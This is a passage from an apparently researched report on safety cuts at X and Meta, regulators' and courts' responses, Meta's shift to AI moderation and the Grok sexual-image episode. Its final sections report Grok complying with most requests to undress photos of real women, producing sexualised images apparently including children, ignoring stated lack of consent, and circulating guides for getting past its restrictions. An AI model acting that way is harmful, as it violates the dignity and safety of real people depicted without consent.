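People had other reasons to post more abuse in 2025. The second period covers the first months of a new presidency, when arguments about Congress were especially bitter. Threats against members of Congress "skyrocketed" that year, according to the title of an Axios article cited by the Carnegie Endowment, so some of the increase on Facebook may reflect a wider rise in political hostility. Recorded threats against Trump on Facebook rose from 800 to 1,900. If CCDH found these in the same set of comments, they grew slightly less than the total.

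The choice of lawmakers might also have exaggerated the increase. If CCDH counted followers after the changes, it would have favoured politicians who became prominent in 2025, and their posts would have attracted more comments whatever Meta's policy. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who received the most abusive comments in the study, may account for a large share of the total.

CCDH wrote that the surge in abuse and the collapse in enforcement "track one another almost exactly", but both also coincided with the change of president. A count of comments on the same politicians' posts on another platform would help separate the two explanations. If threats per comment had risen by 70% there too, Meta's policy would be a poor explanation. A weekly count might also show whether the rise began when Meta turned off its systems or when Trump took office, though the two dates may be too close together to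 tell.

Meta told WIRED that it couldn't address the findings without seeing the whole study, and pointed to its prevalence figures, which had stayed flat. Both sets of figures could be right. Thirty thousand hateful comments over six months would barely affect an average across everything people view on Facebook, even if they made life miserable for 100 politicians and their staff.

WIRED had sent Meta a list of the comments quoted in the study. Meta made no statement about them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules. Some had been online for about a year, so it is difficult to argue that the problem was only CCDH's definition of abuse.

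### Automating the review of new products

Meta also weakened a pre-launch safeguard. Staff had to assess a new feature's risks, such as harm to children or the spread of violent content, and approve the feature before the product team could launch it. In spring 2025 the company began to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

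Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, particularly those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to ask for that review.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit the results. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent content. Katie Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, thought automated checks could reduce duplicated work if people monitored them. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that product teams are judged partly on how fast they launch and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes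 become "box-checking exercises".

Krieger's objection would apply even to an excellent AI system, because the system depends on what the product team tells it. Meta's reviewers had been able to hold a product back, unlike the Twitter staff who warned against selling verification badges. The new process gave much of that power to the product teams the reviewers were supposed to check. Decisions about products in the European Union stayed with Meta's Irish headquarters, which must follow stricter European rules.

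### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta had also been testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as content reviewers. By spring 2025 the models were doing better than people in some policy areas, and Meta was using them to clear harmless posts out of reviewers' queues. That December, Meta said it would need less human review over the next few years.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture supplied some of its moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta employed thousands of these contractors and didn't say how many would lose their work.

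In early results, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. In the first half of 2026, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

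Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently outperforms existing methods. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. The results published with the plan covered scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech, threats or harassment, which depend more on context.

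In March, Meta had described a careful transition over "the next few years". By June, the Financial Times was reporting a faster one, in which language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests and Meta wanted them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The 90% target applied only to those types of content, so it doesn't mean that Meta planned to dismiss 90% of its moderators.

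Meta said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Meta denied other employees' complaints that it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance.

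The Financial Times' sources also said that the change would save billions of dollars, and that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its huge investments in AI. Meta disputed this and said it wanted to improve quality, though it may have wanted both. According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters had reported in March that Meta was considering layoffs of 20% or more to offset its AI costs. Meta later announced cuts of around 10%.

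### Whether headcount still measures protection

When Twitter cut its moderators in 2022, a smaller workforce was a reasonable warning sign because software couldn't do most of their work. By 2026 software could do much more of it. If a language model finds more abuse than a contractor who has a few seconds for each post, replacing the contractor could protect users better. It could also spare people from looking at horrific images all day. Workforce size had become a weaker warning sign, since a company could improve its moderation while halving its review staff, or weaken it by changing the rules without cutting anyone.

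Meta's average improvement was fairly small, though. If people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 13% fewer would be 87. The average could also hide a large improvement on scams and a decline on threats. The best public test on hate speech, the study that tested GPT-5.1 and other models on Twitter posts, found that no model could do the job without human review. Newer models may well be able to, but Meta would have to publish results for hate speech to show that.

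Relying on one model adds a risk beyond having fewer staff, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. Thousands of reviewers make different mistakes, so if one misses a threat, another may catch it after a second report. Suppose a person and a model each miss 10% of threats. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of threats will get past both. If separate safeguard layers use the same model, nearly all of that 10% may get through, and anyone who finds wording that fools the model can use it everywhere.

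Models differ in what they miss. Fasching and Lelkes, researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication, tested seven AI moderation systems on sentences that paired a group of people with a hateful phrase. The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than about attacks based on class or education. Mistral's system was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech. Using several models could therefore catch some mistakes that a single model would miss, though the models would still share some weaknesses.

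Changing models could also change which posts Meta removes, even if no one edits a rule or dismisses a reviewer. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Ordinary software faults can change enforcement just as suddenly. In late 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

Meta was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If the model that removes posts also labels the samples, it may miss the same abuse both times, and Meta's reported figures would leave that abuse out. Staff would have to label at least some of the samples independently to catch this. The new models were trained partly on human decisions, so Meta will still need people to judge new slang and new kinds of threat after most routine human review has ended.

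In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, welcomed the potential for fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight. Users would learn more from those results than from the figure Meta gave the Senate in 2024, a total of around 40,000 safety and security workers. Staff numbers would still be useful if Meta reported how many people check the models' decisions, hear appeals and label samples in each language.

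## How regulators, advertisers and courts pushed back

Jackson writes that people who work in trust and safety have long assumed that self-interest, market pressure or regulation would lead companies to invest in it. From late 2022, advertisers withheld money from X, while regulators and courts imposed fines, reporting duties and damages on several platforms. This pressure forced a good deal of disclosure and led to some new safeguards, mostly for children, but it rarely got companies to replace the staff they had cut.

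### The advertisers who left X

Advertising supplied about 90% of Twitter's $5.1 billion revenue in 2021, much of it from large brands that could easily advertise elsewhere. General Motors, Volkswagen, Pfizer and General Mills paused their advertising within about a week of Elon Musk's purchase. In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

More companies, including IBM, Apple, Disney and Comcast, stopped advertising on the platform that November after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, published screenshots of advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk told the companies, with an obscenity, that he did not want their money, and said the boycott would "kill the company".

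Several of these advertisers had returned to X by late 2024, though they spent much less than before. In March 2025 the research firm Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would rise that year for the first time since the purchase, to about $2.3 billion, roughly half of what Twitter had earned in 2021. Some companies may have returned for reasons unrelated to safety, since Musk was by then a close adviser to President Trump and X was suing advertisers that had stayed away.

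The safety cuts probably cost X more than they saved. Twitter lost 224 safety engineers, and if each had cost $300,000 a year, their departure saved about $67 million a year. Advertising revenue fell by more than $2 billion a year, so the cuts would have lost the company money even if they caused only 5% of that fall. But Musk's own posts also drove advertisers away, and rehiring engineers would not have fixed that.

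X responded to advertisers mainly by giving them tools to keep their ads away from certain words and accounts, and by working with outside firms that measured where ads appeared. These tools protected brands better than users, who could still see hateful posts even when no ads ran next to them.

Meta was much less vulnerable to a boycott. More than 1,000 companies boycotted Facebook in 2020, but its 100 biggest advertisers accounted for only about 6% of its revenue, and many of its millions of smaller advertisers had no good alternative. After Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, its annual revenue rose from about $165 billion to about $201 billion.

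### X's lawsuits against its critics

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, alleging that the group had improperly collected data for reports that cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X also sued Media Matters, alleging that it had manipulated X's software to place the advertisements beside the pro-Nazi posts. A Texas judge let that case proceed, and Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 as its legal costs mounted.

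In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott. The federation ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a small body that set common standards for the content advertisers wanted to avoid and was one of the main ways they coordinated. Companies may decide individually where to advertise, but US competition law can forbid them to agree on a boycott, so X's claim was at least arguable. The federation closed the alliance within days, before any court had ruled on the claim, saying that the case had drained its resources.

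### Australia's questions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner could compel X to disclose its staffing figures but could not order it to rehire staff. When it published the figures, eSafety warned that companies with few safety staff may be less able to respond to hate, leaving the burden on the people experiencing it.

The regulator formally notified X that its answers did not comply. An earlier notice, about child sexual exploitation, had led to a fine of A$610,500 (about US$390,000) in October 2023, after X left some questions blank. X argued that it did not have to answer because the notice was addressed to Twitter, Inc., which had since merged into X Corp. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument in 2024, and X lost an appeal in July 2025.

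The fine was about the annual cost of one or two engineers, so it gave X little financial reason to cooperate. The disclosure mattered more because it let outsiders check claims about how many people had lost their jobs.

### The European decision against X

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to pay for outside audits. They must also publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

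X kept cutting moderators while the law was in force and the Commission was already investigating the company. Its staffing disclosures showed almost 20% fewer moderators than in its previous report, and coverage of seven EU languages instead of eleven. In May 2024 the Commission demanded an explanation.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes three grounds for the fine. X's blue checkmark was deceptive because anyone could buy it without X verifying their identity. X's public library of advertisements contained errors and was difficult to use, which made scams hard to spot. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of the grounds concerned the number of moderators or how much hate X removed.

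The penalty came three years after Twitter ignored its own safety team's warnings about the checkmark. X has since relabelled the accounts from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new label is more accurate, but it doesn't restore the vetting that made the old badge useful for catching impostors.

The remedy for researchers could restore more of what was lost. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping public posts. X has six months to do this and must then submit an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), an EU advisory board of national regulators had judged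 the plan, particularly its auditing, insufficient. The Commission approved it after clarifying several points for X.

X is still appealing the fine despite the plan. Musk, X and xAI Holdings each challenged it at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In a post quoted by the security company Bitdefender, X blamed the fine on an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and serious procedural errors.

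In September the US government asked to join the case on X's side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice objects that the Commission looked past X's corporate structure to hold Musk personally liable and drew in his unrelated American companies. This argument is narrower than Trump's claim that the fine was censorship. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it in court. The case was still pending then.

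The fine, about $137 million, was roughly twice the estimated annual saving from the lost engineers. The Commission has not finished the rest of the investigation it opened in 2023, which also covers illegal content and bears much more directly on whether X has enough moderators. It opened another investigation in January 2026 over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that if regulators can't enforce the law in a case involving child abuse images, they have little hope of enforcing it on more contested material.

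### Britain's deadlines for X

Britain's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine platforms up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In May 2026, without fining X, Ofcom got it to promise to review users' reports faster. Ofcom (2026) says X agreed to review British users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X also agreed to consult experts about its reporting system. If users report an account for illegal terrorist content and X finds that it is run for a banned terrorist organisation, X agreed to block the account in Britain.

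These targets still allow long delays. If X reviewed 85 of every 100 reports after 10 hours and the other 15 after 100 hours, the average would be 23.5 hours, and X would meet both targets even though 15 reports had waited more than four days.

The targets also don't measure whether X makes the right decision. X could meet them by rejecting reports in seconds, and it had already been rejecting more than 99% of Australian reports of hateful conduct. In October, X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

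Ofcom did get X to fix one safeguard after finding that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on the platform. X changed its systems to block it consistently.

Platforms are contesting disclosure in Britain too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X called Ofcom's data request "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Collecting the data does take staff time, but regulators can learn little without asking for detail. Platforms have, for example, given a US senator headcounts too vague to reveal a cut.

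### What Meta kept in Europe

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme, but only in the United States. The programme continued in Europe, and Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of risk decisions about new products in the EU.

The product reviews are better evidence than fact-checking that European law made a difference, because Meta had to satisfy stricter rules in Europe. Meta initially kept fact-checking in every country outside the United States, including many with no equivalent of the DSA, so it may simply have wanted to test Community Notes at home first. European law also doesn't clearly require fact-checking. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

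Meta's narrower definition of hateful conduct applied in Europe as well. Meta still had to deal with illegal hate speech once someone reported it, but the DSA did not stop it from allowing the many insults that are offensive but legal. European users therefore kept some procedures that American users lost, but both could see more lawful abuse.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, giving the company four months to provide easier ways to report illegal content and challenge its moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The commitments followed preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

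Three days later the Commission came close to demanding more resources for moderators. It preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had received billions of views in the EU. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists possible remedies, including better detection, checks on who is advertising, and adequate training and resources for human reviewers.

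Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Meta up to about $12 billion, based on the company's 2025 revenue. That is more than twice what Meta spent on safety and security in 2023. A fine close to that maximum would make underinvestment expensive, but the Commission's decision against X suggests that it may impose a much smaller one.

### American courts

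In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Families, schools and state governments have therefore sued over product design and what companies told the public about safety. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, most of them in a joint federal case, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked.

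Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a case the state brought over child safety and misleading statements to users. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The New Mexico penalty was less than a day of Meta's revenue, but thousands of similar claims could add up to much more.

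This litigation may have prompted some new safeguards. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which extended its existing private-by-default setting to more teenagers and added other restrictions. Congress, parents and foreign regulators were also pressing Meta at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

Pressure from Congress also produced the clearest promise to hire. In January 2024, days before a Senate hearing on child exploitation, X said it would open a safety centre in Austin, Texas, and hire 100 content moderators. It had directly employed only 51 moderators worldwide in May 2023. The new jobs would have been a substantial addition, but they would not have replaced the 224 engineers X had lost. The promise also doesn't show that X filled the jobs.

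American lawsuits also made moderation costly. In January 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. X reportedly paid about $10 million the following month, although a judge had already dismissed the case against Twitter and Trump was still appealing. YouTube paid $24.5 million that September. An executive who saw both kinds of lawsuit might reasonably conclude that the company should invest in protecting children and avoid moderating political speech.

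The courts also limited what American states could make platforms disclose. California required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024, a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce them against X. Australia and the EU could still demand this kind of information about moderation.

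### Did safety work turn into compliance?

In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman argue that the field only appears to be collapsing. Citron has advised technology companies on safety for years, and Waldman has studied how such companies translate law into routines. They accept that companies have fired safety workers and removed safeguards, but they think the remaining work has shifted from making online spaces healthier to complying with the law, and that paperwork has replaced collaboration.

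Platformer similarly argued in 2025 that the DSA had sped up the change by turning an idealistic profession into "a system of boxes for the lawyers to check". Companies could relax where American law demanded less. Jackson (2025) notes in *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* that some observers call the result "performative compliance", meaning that companies go through the motions of following new rules.

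Much of the evidence fits this account. X cut nearly all its ties with outside advisers, then agreed with regulators to produce audits and quarterly figures. Safety workers told Platformer that their jobs had mostly stayed the same and that they were building age checks and systems to detect grooming. Meta stopped searching automatically for many lesser violations but kept doing so for illegal material.

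The thesis fits X less well. Twitter had lost 80% of its safety engineers by May 2023, before the DSA's main duties applied to it, and it kept cutting moderators after they took effect. Companies can also neglect harms that are plainly illegal. Platformer cites an NBC report from June 2025 that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising child abuse material on X, after X stopped working with an outside company that had helped detect it. X said it would use its own technology instead. It is fair to say that some of X's safeguards collapsed, even if X now employs people to write reports for regulators.

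The new work is also more than paperwork. An age check is a real barrier, and a form that makes threats easier to report can get them removed. Researchers cannot find out whether hate speech has fallen since 2023 without the data that X must now provide.

Companies did a great deal of work to comply with the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties, which took effect in July 2025, but the early results are not encouraging. The share of British children who encountered harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Nine months is a short time, though, and exposure might have risen without the law.

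To test Citron and Waldman's thesis properly, researchers would need to know how many safety workers each company employed in legal reporting, product design, engineering and review before and after the new laws, but the published headcounts don't separate these jobs. If the number in legal reporting had grown while the others shrank, that would be strong evidence for the thesis.

### The burden on lawful speech

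Complying too eagerly with a privacy law usually does users little harm. An article in Lawfare argues that speech is different, because a platform that wants to stay out of trouble can delete anything that might be illegal. It risks a fine if it leaves up an illegal threat, but may lose only an annoyed user if it deletes a legitimate joke. Deadlines like the ones X accepted in Britain could make this worse by leaving less time to consider context.

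Australia's regulator, eSafety, went too far in April 2024 when it tried to make X hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere, although X had already blocked them in Australia. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order in May, and eSafety dropped the case in June. If it had won, Australian officials could have decided what people in other countries were allowed to see.

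Companies may also stop carrying a whole category of speech to avoid legal risk. Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in 2025 because they considered new transparency rules unworkable. Campaigners lost two of their main ways to reach voters, even though the rules didn't ban these advertisements.

The objection is weaker against the fine on X, which concerned deception and access to information and did not require X to delete any opinion. The DSA also gives users some protection against wrongful removals by requiring platforms to explain their decisions and let people appeal. Meta's new commitments cover these appeals as well as reports of illegal content. But users can appeal only after a post is removed, and someone who commented on that day's news may not bother.

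Meta could help settle how large the problem is by publishing its enforcement precision separately for Europe and the United States. If reviewers found many more wrongful removals in Europe under the same written rules, that would be good evidence that the law was leading Meta to remove lawful speech there.

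## Grok on X: a chatbot run by the company that made the cuts

In the winter of 2025–26, users of X got the platform's chatbot, Grok, to publish millions of sexualised images, many made from photographs of real women. Elon Musk owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI, so he controlled the model's safeguards and the moderation of its posts.

Musk started xAI in 2023 and released Grok that November. He wanted to use X's posts, comments and images to help train it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as between entities "under common control". Musk was in charge of X before and after both deals. SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX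 IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

### What users could ask for

Grok has an account on X, where users can ask it questions or have it alter pictures, and it posts the results publicly. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind non-consensual sexual images, cites a May 2025 article in 404 Media which reported that Grok would undress women in pictures it posted publicly on X. That August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

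On 29 December, X gave users a new feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Users could choose a photo of a woman they didn't know and ask Grok in a few words to put her in a bikini. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

### How researchers estimated the volume

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

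The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and judged that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Because the figure for children rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

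The two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate measured consent. Some users had altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and other images may have shown invented people, so 3 million is not a count of victims. But if even a tenth of the images showed real people who hadn't consented, Grok made 300,000 such images in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

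Researchers could make these estimates only because Grok's account posted in public. They have no comparable way to count what people make privately in Grok's app, or with other companies' image generators.

### What X restricted, and when

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted in early January that "lapses in safeguards" had occurred and that a fix was under way. The chatbot writes its own posts, so this is weak evidence of what the company knew or was doing.

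On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still use it to undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced graphic images for free, according to Futurism. On 14 January, X stopped all users worldwide from getting Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to block other ways of making such images with Grok in places where the images were illegal.

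The account then largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app remained more permissive, and users in the United States could still use it to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to The News International, Reuters also found that Grok generated sexualised images of people after users explicitly said that the subjects did not consent.

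In June 2026, five months after the restrictions, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including images of celebrities and an American elected official. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) notes that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Wired was looking for examples and did not estimate a total, so its dozens can't be compared directly with January's millions.

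### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, announcing within two weeks of the surge that they were blocking Grok, The Record reported. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. California's attorney general also began an inquiry.

Musk's division of his services between companies affected what Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could investigate the sharing of illegal images on X but not the standalone Grok service for producing them, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation. The company had also restricted the standalone app less than Grok on X. Britain's data protection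 regulator opened its own investigation the same day, which included xAI, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and its version of Grok with their own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, has not yet issued provisional findings, and plans another update before the end of the year.

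The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December either. Vergnolle, who studied X's compliance with the Digital Services Act, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to exclude a chatbot from their risk assessments by treating it as a separate product.

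French prosecutors summoned Musk in April 2026 for questioning about several allegations, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, says that SpaceX told prospective investors it could lose access to some markets because of the various inquiries.

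New rules arrived before any of these cases ended. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU has no fixed deadline, but its ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

### Who worked on safety at xAI

The best account of xAI's safety work is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, among others. Two people told the reporters that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

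That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size isn't a measure of how many people worked on sexual images. A small group of senior leaders in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour was responsible for preventing other widespread harms. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, a few weeks before the image feature launched. The Post does not give their reasons, so it would be wrong to assume they left in protest.

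xAI had also changed how it trained Grok. It originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed the chatbot's output, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had dropped this precaution, and one worker was told it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. Musk was meanwhile promoting a new measure of success called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

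X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically provocative. She is not a neutral witness, because she was in a custody dispute with him and had sued over deepfakes of herself, but former employees describe a similar direction.

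### Which safeguard layers failed

Grok should have refused requests to digitally undress strangers, but it usually complied. A person who worked with the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of these requests since spring 2025. This is one worker's impression, but the number of these images in January also suggests that refusals were rare.

An output filter could have checked each picture before Grok's account posted it. SpaceX tells investors that it uses classifiers, filters and human review across its platforms, but doesn't say which of them checked Grok's images in December. Whatever X had in place let through millions of sexualised images. Existing tools could have caught many of them. The Times sorted its half a million images with a freely available image model and a moderation tool from OpenAI. Such a filter would also have blocked some harmless swimwear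 pictures, but X accepted that two weeks later when it banned bikini edits of real people.

Removing images after they were posted was poorly suited to the problem. X found child abuse material mainly by checking for matches in a database of known images, and a newly edited photograph has no match there. Human reviewers would have struggled with the volume. Checking 4.6 million images in 11 days would have required each of the roughly 2,300 safety staff X reported in 2024 to review about 180 a day on top of their other work.

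User reports could at best have led X to take down images that others had already seen. They also depend on the victim finding the image, and Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that people can be targeted without having an account. But users' complaints had warned X early. A June 2025 post about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views, and X still launched the editing feature six months later. X has not published figures on how quickly it handled reports in January.

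Most of these failures came from two decisions. xAI relaxed its limits on sexual content, and it then gave everyone on X an image editor that posted its results in public. The editor would have done much less harm if Grok had refused to undress people. If the permissive model had stayed in a private app, people could still have made the images, but Grok would not have posted millions of them on X. The push to attract users probably contributed to both decisions. The gap in the image database was older and would have existed under any owner.

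Twitter's earlier staff cuts are harder to blame. With more safety engineers, X might have built a classifier for AI-generated nudity in time. But the remaining staff warned of the danger, as Twitter's safety team had done before the paid-verification launch in 2022, and neither team could stop the product. More staff would have helped only if managers had let them delay the launch or limit the feature.

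### The company's account

Musk said that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That is compatible with the Center's estimate of 23,000 images, because the Center also counted images of children in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. His statement doesn't address the complaint about those images, or about images of adults who had not consented.

Musk also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes has unexpected results, which the company fixes immediately. Some users did look for ways around the restrictions, but hacking is a poor explanation for millions of images that people could get by asking in plain words. He said Grok's adult settings in the United States would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. That policy is defensible for fictional characters, but most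 of the criticism concerned real people.

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same penalties as someone who uploaded it. Penalizing users is fair, since they chose the targets, but the company had built the tool and ran the account that published the pictures.

The company can also point out that the problem is much bigger than Grok. Shultz and colleagues found that one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of the harm, they found, came from small sites, often based offshore, though none of those sites had an audience as large as X's.

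The episode may have helped Grok commercially, at least at first. Worldwide daily downloads of its app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and X's head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images. But in August 2026, SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). That sum also covers privacy and patent disputes, but if only a tenth of it relates to Grok's images, that share would pay for more than 100 safety engineers for a year at $300,000 each.

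### How much depended on Musk

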